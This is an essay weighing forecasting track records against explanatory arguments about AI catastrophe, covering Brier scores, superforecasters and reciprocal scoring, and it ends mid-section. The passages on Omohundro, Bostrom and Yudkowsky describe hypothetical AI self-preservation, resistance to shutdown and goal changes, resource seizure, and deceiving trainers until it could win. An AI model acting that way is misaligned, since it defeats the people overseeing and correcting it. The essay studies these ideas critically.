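# Forecasting accuracy and explanatory argument in judgements about AI risk

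## Two grounds for believing a claim about AI risk

Researchers who study AI risk ask how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to do serious harm, how it would do so, and how soon. Nobody can answer these questions by experiment, so people who need a view rely on two kinds of evidence: probabilities from forecasters with a good record, and arguments about how the harm would come about. The two often support different conclusions, and anyone who regulates, funds or builds AI systems acts on some mixture of them.

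One person might use forecasters' track records to judge the claim that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2050. If a group that did well on hundreds of earlier questions puts the chance at 3%, this person thinks a sensible outsider should start at 3%. A second person might ignore track records and argue from a sequence of events. On this argument, companies will build systems that pursue goals over months or years, and those goals will differ somewhat from what the companies intended. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if nobody shuts it down and it controls more money and computers, so a capable enough system will prevent shutdown and gain these resources at people's expense. The second person thinks anyone who accepts each step should take the claim seriously, whoever puts it forward.

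Someone who doubts a claim about AI risk because accurate forecasters think it unlikely can argue for a long time with someone who accepts it because of an explanatory argument, without either addressing the other's reasons. The first person cannot say which step in the argument fails, while the second has no earlier cases to cite in which this kind of reasoning gave the right answer.

As worded, the claim is also too vague for either of them. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, note that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and that if the event doesn't happen, the forecaster can always reply that it nearly did or that it will happen later. To turn the claim into something that can be forecast, someone has to make its terms precise, for instance "the actions of AI systems will kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year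 period before 2050". A **forecast** is a probability that someone gives in advance to an event that people can later check. A question whose outcome is known is a **resolved question**, and a forecaster's scores on resolved questions make up a **track record**.

An **explanatory argument** is reasoning about what would cause an outcome and by what steps. Some writers call it a mechanistic argument. Forecasters have reasons too, but a listener can trust a good forecaster's estimate of 3% without reading them. A listener who accepts an explanatory argument relies on the reasoning itself, so the person making it need not have ever made a forecast.

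### Calibration is not accuracy

Forecasters are **calibrated** when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 20% of the events they put at 20% happen. Calibration is only part of good forecasting. Suppose Ruth and Karl each answer five questions about the coming year in the AI industry. The questions and numbers are invented.

| Will this happen within the year? | Outcome | Ruth | Her squared gap | Karl | His squared gap |
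|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named company doubles its revenue | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 70% | 0.09 |
| A named country bans a chatbot | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| A named chief executive resigns | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| A court orders a model off the market | No | 20% | 0.04 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Two named companies merge | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.16** | | **0.032** |

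The **Brier score** is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

Ruth's calibration is perfect, because she gave each of five events a 20% chance and one of them happened. But her forecasts don't help anyone who wants to know which event to prepare for, because they are all the same. Karl's calibration looks worse, as far as five questions can show. None of the three events he put at 10% happened, and the one he put at 70% did. His score is still five times better than Ruth's, because he gave a high probability to the event that happened. Forecasting researchers call this skill "discrimination".

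The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) made the same comparison with rain. He listed ten forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier added the gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs to 2, and halving his figures puts them on the scale in the table. He pointed out that a good match between stated and observed frequencies does not by itself show how useful the forecasts are.

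He also wanted a score that forecasters could not expect to improve by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose Karl believes that an event has probability *p* and states *q*. His expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). His forecast doesn't affect *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so he does best by stating what he believes. Shading the forecast towards caution or drama increases his expected penalty.

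Ruth probably got her 20% from a **base rate**, which is how often an event has happened in a chosen set of comparable cases, called the reference class. If one in five similar questions came out "yes" in past years, 20% is a fair place to start. Good reference classes are rare in world politics. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) observe in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that analysts can't see thousands of versions of the Syrian civil war, and that the Cuban Missile Crisis is only a partial precedent for Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine.

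Choosing a base rate for an AI catastrophe is even harder. No new technology has killed a tenth of humanity, so a reference class of new technologies gives a base rate of zero. The rate is much higher if the class is occasions when a much more capable species moved into the territory of a less capable one. The choice of class largely determines the estimate, and people can only defend that choice with an argument about what makes the cases alike. Forecasting accuracy and explanatory argument are therefore less separate as grounds for belief than they first appear.

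### How superforecasters got their name

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran his first forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s. By 2005, when he published *Expert Political Judgment*, he had about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects from the growth of emerging markets to the risk of war between states. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicts more of the same, according to *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011). Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the experts were also overconfident, and that when they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

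Some experts did better than others because of how they thought, not because of their politics, qualifications or access to secret information. Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's names for the two styles of thinking: hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes draw on many sources, doubt themselves and change their minds. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins summarises the book as finding that foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination.

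The poor average score of Tetlock's hedgehogs ought to worry anyone who believes in an AI catastrophe on the strength of a single powerful argument, since that is roughly how a hedgehog reasons. But Tetlock scored people over many subjects, and a group with a poor average can still contain someone with a sound argument about one of them. The economist John Cochrane, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, also defended hedgehogs on questions about what would change if a government adopted some policy. Past correlations are a poor guide there (sunny forecasts tend to precede sunny days, but changing the forecast won't change the weather), and in his view a few firm principles about cause and effect do better.

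The 2005 results may also understate how well people can forecast. Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity, so their public reputations were not at stake. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study gave participants little incentive to do their best.

Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at forecasting world events, with accuracy measured by the Brier score. *Compromising improves forecasting*, a reanalysis of the data, gives examples of the questions, including whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through 31 January 2012. Most questions resolved within about 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers,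 Stone and colleagues, 2015) counted more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events in the first two years.

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock belonged to, won. As part of its method, it grouped the most accurate 2% of its forecasters each year, whom it called **superforecasters**, into elite teams. The superforecasters did not slip back towards the average from one year to the next. Some experts the project consulted had expected no benefit from the teams, because the top 2% in any year would include many lucky people whose luck wouldn't last. In the second year, five teams of twelve beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth year.

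That is strong evidence of a real and lasting skill, but it comes from people working in a particular setting. The project's own account, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", and credits motivation and a stimulating environment alongside ability. The superforecasters worked in teams, on questions with fixed dates, and learned the answers quickly. They would not get that quick feedback on questions about AI in 2050.

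### Reasoning from goals

The case for worrying about AI developed separately from all this. Its early proponents had no track record, and they reasoned from how a machine with a goal would act. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was already doing this in *Science* in 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) warned that if the rules for victory in a war game do not match what a country really wants, a machine that plays by them may win on points while sacrificing the country. Half a century later, the post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, remarked on how closely the passage matches the forum's own themes.

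Omohundro (2008) gave the argument its best-known form, using the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers take special care, such a robot will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It does not need malice, or even a wish to live, to do these things. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarised the reasoning. A robot that is switched off plays no chess, so a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on.

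In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this into two general claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to adopt them. His plainest example is self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for that goal if the agent still exists then, so it has a reason to keep existing even if its designers put no value on its survival. It has a similar reason to prevent changes to its goal, because a future version with a different goal would stop pursuing the current goal.

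This reasoning is attractive to someone who has to judge risk because it needs no past cases. Bostrom thinks it can predict some of an agent's behaviour when almost nothing is known about the agent's final goals, and that it works better the more intelligent the agent is. A track record, by contrast, is most useful for systems and events that resemble earlier ones.

But the theses are weaker than they sound. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle, and Bostrom says explicitly that it doesn't show how easy any of them would be to build. The instrumental convergence thesis is qualified with "likely" and "many", and it includes no probability or date. Concluding that there will be "a catastrophe by 2050" requires several further premises: that companies build agents of this kind, that the safeguards fail, that the agents are capable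 enough to win, and that all of this happens in time.

Some critics reject the starting point. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves for which its designers defined it. Stopping someone from pulling the plug isn't a chess move, so no amount of computing power would lead the program to consider it. This seems right about ordinary chess programs, but it has much less force against a system that can already write code or operate a computer, because interfering with its own shutdown may be among the actions it searches over. Researchers can test what real systems of that kind do.

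### Which claims can anyone score?

Some claims about AI can be proved wrong much sooner than others. **Near-term, measurable claims** are the easiest to check, such as that an AI system will reach a given score on a named test by the end of next year, or that a named company will release a model before June. Forecasters learn within a year or two whether they were right, and they can make hundreds of such forecasts, so they build their track records on AI from these claims.

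Long-run claims can be just as precise as short-run ones, but they take longer to check. With careful wording, someone could score "AI systems will do most of today's office work by 2050", but only in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament that brought together superforecasters and experts on particular risks. It collected forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050 so that researchers can eventually see whether the people who were accurate early are also accurate late, though most of that comparison is still decades off.

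**Catastrophic claims** are a separate class because of the size of the harm they predict, whatever their date. If the catastrophe happens, the forecasts can't be scored in time to be useful, and after an extinction nobody would be left to score them. If it doesn't happen, that single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster who said 1% was more accurate than one who said 10%. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other risk (for human extinction from all causes by 2100, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%), and a government can't use scores to decide which group to believe while the answer still matters.

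A claim that AI will cause a catastrophe can still include near-term predictions. If the argument from goals is right, some systems should interfere with their own shutdown in tests well before any could do so on a large scale. A forecaster can assign a probability to this and be scored within the year. One of the harder problems in the field is judging whether accurate near-term forecasts are much evidence for the larger claim.

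For a question about next year's test scores, a forecaster's good record may be nearly all that an outsider needs. A good record is less helpful for judging the claim about a catastrophe by 2050, because the forecasters earned their records on other kinds of question. The explanatory argument for that claim is also uncertain, because it rests on steps that nobody has yet seen happen together.

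## What a record of past forecasts can show

Forecasters' past record may be too short to show whether they get very small probabilities right, even on the kinds of question they have already answered. Their skill may also not carry over to forecasting a catastrophe decades away.

### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Suppose Ruth and Karl, the invented forecasters from the previous section, forecast a long list of unlikely events. Ruth gives each event a 1% chance, Karl gives each 0.1%, and Ruth is right. If the events were disasters, a government that listened to Karl might spend a tenth of what it should on preventing them. So it matters how many questions have to resolve before Ruth's Brier score is better than Karl's.

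When an event doesn't happen, Ruth's penalty is 0.0001 and Karl's is 0.000001, so Karl does better by 0.000099. When an event does happen, Ruth's penalty is 0.9801 and Karl's is 0.998001, so Ruth does better by 0.017901. Karl wins about 99 questions in every 100 by tiny margins, and Ruth's one win is about 180 times as large as each of his. Her average advantage per question is

0.01 × 0.017901 − 0.99 × 0.000099 = 0.000081.

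This equals (*p* − *q*)², where *p* is the true chance and *q* is Karl's forecast. Brier's rule gave the same penalty for misstating a probability in the previous section.

Luck easily swamps an advantage this small. The standard deviation of the difference on a single question (roughly, how far it tends to stray from its average) is 2(*p* − *q*)√(*p*(1 − *p*)), or about 0.0018, which is 22 times the advantage itself. Over *n* questions Ruth's expected lead grows in proportion to *n* and the noise only in proportion to √*n*, so she does pull clear eventually. A one-sided test at the usual 5% level requires a lead of 1.645 standard deviations, and her expected lead gets there at

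*n* = (1.645 × 0.00179 ÷ 0.000081)² ≈ 1,300 questions.

Even then she has only a 50% chance of passing, because half the time her lead will be smaller than expected. For an 80% chance she needs about 3,000 questions. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and ten questions about whether the same war will spread provide much less information than ten about unrelated things.

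A likelihood ratio draws more evidence from the same outcomes. It compares how probable the outcomes were on Ruth's forecasts with how probable they were on Karl's. Every event that happens multiplies the odds in Ruth's favour by 0.01 ÷ 0.001 = 10, and every event that doesn't happen multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.991. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so if her forecasts are right, the log odds in her favour rise by an average of 0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln 0.991 ≈ 0.014 per question. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3, so the expected evidence reaches that level after about 210 questions. This method needs fewer questions partly because it has an easier task, as it assumes that either Ruth or Karl is exactly right.

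The result also varies widely around the average. There is a 12% chance that none of the 210 events happens, in which case the odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of Karl, who is wrong. If one event happens, Karl and Ruth are nearly level, and if two happen, the odds are 15 to 1 in favour of Ruth. Her odds pass 20 to 1 only if three or more events happen, which has a probability of about 35%.

| True chance (Ruth) | Karl's forecast | Questions for an even chance of passing the Brier test | Questions for expected odds of 20 to 1 |
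|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 120 | 21 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,300 | 210 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 13,000 | 2,100 |

The first two years of IARPA's tournament covered 199 events, which were enough to show who could tell likely events from unlikely ones but too few to check whether anyone's forecasts of 0.1% were accurate. Estimates of AI risk can also differ far more than Ruth's and Karl's. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates.

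### When the event has never happened

For a catastrophe with no precedent, the record contains only years in which it didn't happen. If the catastrophe has a chance *r* of happening in any one year, the chance of *n* years in a row without it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *r* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So after *n* years without the catastrophe, an observer can reject annual rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, but can't reject lower rates at that level.

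Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, for example, which puts an upper bound of about 3.7% on the yearly rate. At that rate, a nuclear war within a century would be 98% likely. The same record also fits a rate a thousand times lower. Lowering the bound to 0.1% a year would take 3,000 years without nuclear war. With very few trials, the shortcut is inaccurate and the exact formula is needed. For four years of widely used chatbots without a global catastrophe, that formula gives an upper bound as high as 53% a year. Counting days or individual conversations would make *n* much larger, but this would be valid only if each one tested the same risk, and next year's systems will be able to do things that this year's cannot.

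A period without catastrophes can also give the less accurate forecaster the better score. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023), a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a large catastrophe, such as a pandemic. A forecaster who correctly says 2% gets a penalty of 0.0004 for each year without a catastrophe, while a forecaster who says 0% gets none. The second forecaster has the better score until a catastrophe happens. The chance of no catastrophe is 82% over ten years (0.98¹⁰) and 36% over fifty.

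When the catastrophe happens, the forecaster who said 0% receives a penalty of 1, and the better forecaster, who said 2%, receives 0.9604. The difference, 0.0396, is enough to offset the better forecaster's extra penalties from 99 years without a catastrophe, so the better forecaster usually takes the lead immediately. But in about one possible history in seven, at least 99 such years pass first, and the better forecaster is still not ahead after the catastrophe.

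Something similar could happen to real experts. In 1997 Tetlock asked specialists in nuclear proliferation and other well-informed people how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next ten years, the specialists gave an average of 5% and the others gave 13%, so the specialists scored better when no nuclear war came. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. Over the 10- and 25-year questions together, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73, even though their knowledge and reasoning were the same.

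Tetlock and colleagues suggest switching to a logarithmic score for such events. Its penalty is −ln *f*, where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so anyone who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty. This gives forecasters a strong reason not to round a small risk down to zero, but the score still can't show who is right before the event.

### From one year to twenty-five

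Sempere points out that habits learned on short-run questions may make long-run forecasts worse. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for the next six months but may be wrong for the next thirty years, and a forecaster who follows it by intuition may not know where the intuition came from. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with views about long-run risk, so weighting people by their short-run scores would hardly have changed the group's answer.

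A person can be well calibrated about the next year and still misjudge the risk over a century, because their forecasts for different periods may not be consistent with each other. If a risk stays constant and periods are independent, an event with probability *f* in each period has probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ of happening at least once in *T* periods. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance in five years should then give it 41% in twenty-five. In Tetlock's data, most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts by less than this formula implies, perhaps because they stayed anchored to their first number.

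There is little evidence on how well anyone forecasts over ten years or more. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives examples from old collections of forecasts. One, from 1980, was that world population would grow by 55%, to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, but the forecasters gave no margin of error by which to judge whether they were right. Other forecasts rely on measurements that nobody can now find.

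Reviews of famous futurists have the same problem, and their conclusions differ. Sempere reports that Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, thought the futurists' record was fine. Dan Luu's more detailed review found that futurists who applied a few big ideas to everything did badly, even when the ideas were correct. He found that the more accurate ones knew their subject deeply and learned from past errors.

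Tetlock himself wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015), in a passage Sempere quotes, that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and a few lucky hits. But he had collected some forecasts that had not yet been scored. He had asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last of these questions resolved in 2022.

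| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear powers: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear powers: stating the true base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: stating the true base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows are a demanding comparison because they use the frequencies Tetlock and colleagues observed afterwards, which nobody could have known when forecasting. Specialists in proliferation easily beat the base rates at 10 and 25 years. On borders, both groups beat the base rate, but specialist knowledge added nothing.

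In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues also measured how well each group separated events that happened from events that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The proliferation specialists' score fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at twenty-five, while the border forecasters' score fell from 0.86 to 0.75. To explain the difference, they accept the view of one commentator, Treisman, that long-range forecasting works where causes are regular. A country needs certain technology and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for them, whereas borders change for many local reasons.

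These results show that some forecasting 25 years ahead is possible, but they don't support much more than that. The specialists' success depends heavily on their forecasts for India, Pakistan and North Korea. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they posed "easy questions in a placid period of history". Anyone who cites the study in support of long-range forecasts about AI would need grounds other than a track record for thinking that AI catastrophes resemble bomb programmes more than border disputes.

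### New subjects and changing times

Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly by forecasting politics and economics, and their skill may not fully carry over to technology. The forecasting website Metaculus analysed all 152 AI questions it had resolved. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the forecasts were clearly better than chance but worse than the site's average across all subjects. This suggests that general forecasting ability helps with AI questions, but less than a forecaster's overall score would imply.

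Good forecasters also disagree about AI. Sempere observes that Samotsvety expects much more transformation from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. An outsider who decides to trust people with good records can therefore get quite different answers depending on which of them they ask.

Forecasters who did well in stable times may have learned to expect stability. Writing in 2023, Sempere called the preceding period one of comparative technological stagnation, and suggested that forecasters had adapted to it much as start-ups had adapted to low interest rates. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extending a trend works well for tasks that AI can already do at a basic level, but badly for tasks it can't yet do, because those have no trend to extend. On this view, forecasters who rely on extrapolation will underestimate how far and how fast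 AI's abilities will spread. The argument seems right about new abilities, but it doesn't follow that every prediction of rapid change is correct.

Sempere is also unsure that anyone has thought of the right hypothesis, and updating on evidence only shifts belief among hypotheses that someone has thought of. Observers in general failed to foresee the rise of large language models, and so did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on AI risk for years.

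Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI", so a group can appear to disagree about the future when its members are using different definitions. Publishing a high risk estimate may also lead people to reduce the risk, which makes a good forecast look inaccurate. Researchers can ask for the probability if nobody acts, but they can't score the answer once somebody does.

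Still, Sempere thinks forecasting compares tolerably well with the alternatives, many of which amount to trusting pundits. One option he describes is to ask forecasters short-run and long-run questions together, wait for the short-run ones to resolve, and give more weight to the long-run answers of those who did best. He calls this a "Faustian bargain" because it works only if skill at short-run questions carries over to long-run ones.

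### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Some researchers have tried to score forecasts without using the outcome. Under **reciprocal scoring**, organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person based on how close their answer is to another group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this is attractive because the accurate answer is the natural choice if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy.

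Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, illustrate this with three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie can each answer 0 without thinking, answer 100 million after a quick search, or do serious modelling and answer 500 million. They win a prize if all three answers match. Matching on 0 wins the same prize as matching on 500 million, and if all three answer 0, nobody gains by changing their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group always does the modelling, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, they can win only by doing it too.

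The second condition is the weak point. In Karger and colleagues' formal model, each forecaster has a private estimate that is correct on average. Reporting it is the best strategy because it is also the best guess at what the others will report. Suppose that everyone's estimate contains the same error *b*, perhaps because they have all read the same mistaken model. Reporting it is still the best strategy, since the payment depends only on how well they predict other people's answers, so the forecasters can agree almost perfectly while all being wrong by about *b*. If their individual errors are independent with variance σ², the average of *N* forecasts has an expected squared error of *b*² + σ²/*N*. A bigger group reduces σ²/*N* but not *b*².

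Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did resolve. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast things such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases at the end of that month. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and told a third group that nobody would score them. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the unscored group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

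This is encouraging, but the questions resolved in under four weeks. The panel also seems to have consisted of the study's 17 superforecasters, who were competing for their own accuracy prize. People in the matching group were therefore trying to match forecasts from people who had an incentive to be accurate, and nobody would have that incentive on a question about 2100.

A second study came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans COVID-19 would kill, with and without each of 13 policies, and each forecaster earned more for matching the other team. The teams worked separately, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000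 people died in the first nine months of that year.

The first miss was moderate, since the outcome fell near the forecasters' own 75th percentile. They may also have ranked the policies well despite getting the totals wrong. Later research found, as they had judged, that banning large gatherings saved relatively few lives, but it found only weak support for the stay-at-home order, which they had ranked as the best single policy. The forecasters' agreement with each other did not indicate which of their judgements later research would support.

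Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that pay people according to how well their answers predict other people's answers. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) warns that such schemes usually have other stable outcomes besides honesty, some of which pay at least as well. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the first experimental test, in 2014, in which workers recruited online soon converged on false answers that earned them more. According to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), the workers told the truth more often when they received a fixed payment. The test was harsh, though, because the workers played many rounds, which gave them time to learn to coordinate, and nobody explained to them that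 honesty was also a stable outcome.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still think the approach is worth developing for catastrophic risks. They argue that the expected number of lives saved would be enormous even if it improved judgement only over the next one to five years. This is a reasonable case for more research, but it doesn't yet justify believing any particular estimate.

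The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have understood the risks better, or they may have found the group's views easier to guess because their own were close to the middle. Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100 to find out which explanation is right.

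## What an explanation can add to a record

A good record can come from a process that will soon stop producing good results. Someone who knows how the process works can sometimes predict this, which is impossible from the record alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to kill everyone, illustrated this with a parable about an investment fraud.

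### The investors who always got their money

Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, imagines a company called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated. Everyone who invested with its founder, Bernie Bankman, and withdrew their money two years later received 144% of their investment. The company's spokesperson urges the audience to trust this observation over anyone's theories about Bankman's motives. A character called the Epistemologist replies that "past investors got 144%" and "the next investors will get 144%" are separate claims. Nobody has observed the future payments, or the rule used to infer them from past ones. That rule depends on a theory about Bankman, and the view that he is honest is as much a theory as the view that he is a crook.

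Suppose he is a crook who invests nothing and pays each group of investors out of the next group's deposits. If the first group puts in £100,000, he needs £144,000 from the second group two years later and about £207,000 from the third. After 20 years he needs £3.8 million from a single group, after 50 years £910 million, and after 100 years £8.3 trillion. He will run out of new investors long before then. Each payout improves his record but also increases the amount he needs for the next one, so the way he makes the payments guarantees that they will end. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the collapse gets closer as the record grows.

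A perfect record may even count against Bankman. An excellent honest fund that makes 20% in half of all years has a 1 in 32 chance of doing so five years in a row, while a fraudster can pay 20% every year until the money runs out. The Epistemologist uses this kind of outside knowledge when he says reliable returns of 20% are very hard to get.

The Epistemologist can't say when the scheme will collapse, so the spokesperson calls his theory unfalsifiable. He replies that "this coin always lands heads" is easier to refute than "this coin is fair", but being easier to refute is no reason to believe the first claim.

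Yudkowsky aims the parable at people who argue that because AI systems have been pleasant so far, much more capable ones will be pleasant too. He sketches a sequence in which early systems are too weak to consider harming anyone, and later ones talk about it until companies train them to stop. A still more capable system knows what its trainers want to see and shows it to them, until it calculates that it would win a fight. On this account, a friendly system and a hostile one would behave alike for years, and no one could tell them apart from their records.

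The AI version is weaker than the financial one because Bankman's debts must, by arithmetic, outgrow his deposits whatever he intends, while there is no similar mathematical reason for a well-behaved AI system to turn hostile. The sequence describes how a good record could mislead people, but showing that it probably does would require further evidence.

### What the parable takes for granted

Readers can tell from the company's name that Bankman is a fraud before the argument begins. A cautious investor could in any case look up how often people who promised high, steady returns turned out to be crooks, without needing a theory of his motives. The investor would then be choosing between two records, Bankman's own and that of similar schemes, and would need an explanation mainly to decide which was relevant.

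In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), by contrast, use the example of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. Generosity would explain the cookies, and so would a plot to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one. They apply the same reasoning to the idea that today's AI systems are hiding murderous goals.

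Both stories rely on a base rate that the reader already has. People who promise a steady 20% return are often frauds, and colleagues hardly ever poison cookies. Nobody has a base rate for AI systems more capable than people, so neither story can show which case such a system would resemble.

Barnett and colleagues also argue differently from the spokesperson. They say it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence of a hostile superintelligence that already exists. But they argue that a theory about how training shapes AI systems should make testable predictions about earlier systems, and they say they can find none in Yudkowsky's work.

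A more general doubt goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that people learn what causes what from experience, never from reasoning alone. He also warned against drawing long chains of consequences, because something usually happens to upset them. "A superintelligent system would destroy humanity" is a claim about cause and effect, and nobody has seen such a system. A follower of Hume would therefore want evidence from real AI systems and distrust any confident estimate reached by reasoning alone. The AI company Anthropic took a milder view of this kind in 2023, saying it found even near-future systems hard to predict and that predicting the safety of later ones without experiments seemed harder still.

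This is a good reason for wide uncertainty, but it doesn't support a low estimate. Hume also held that experience can't prove that the future will resemble the past, which is almost what the Epistemologist tells the spokesperson. Someone who follows Hume consistently should be as wary of saying 0.1% as of saying 95%.

Direct evidence also shows that people sometimes predict better when they ignore the details of their own case. *Blind Empiricism* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a 2002 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross of when people finished their Christmas shopping. People who planned where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Students who expected to finish an assignment ten days early finished one day early, which is also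 when they said they usually finished such work.

Yudkowsky accepts this result but thinks people apply it too widely. In the parable, the Epistemologist sets two conditions for relying on past cases. There must be only one defensible reference class, and the new case must resemble the past cases as closely as they resemble each other. Another year's Christmas shopping meets both conditions, and superintelligent AI meets neither. But hardly any important political question would meet both, and superforecasters have done well on many of those.

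### Predicting a storm and stopping one

A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but holding the needle still won't prevent the storm, because low air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. A sailor who only has to decide whether to leave port can use the barometer without knowing this, but someone who wants to change the outcome has to know what causes it.

Forecasts about policies have the same problem. A **conditional forecast** is the probability of one event given that another happens, written P(Y|X). It can differ greatly from a **causal forecast**, which is the probability of the first event if someone makes the second happen, written P(Y|do(X)).

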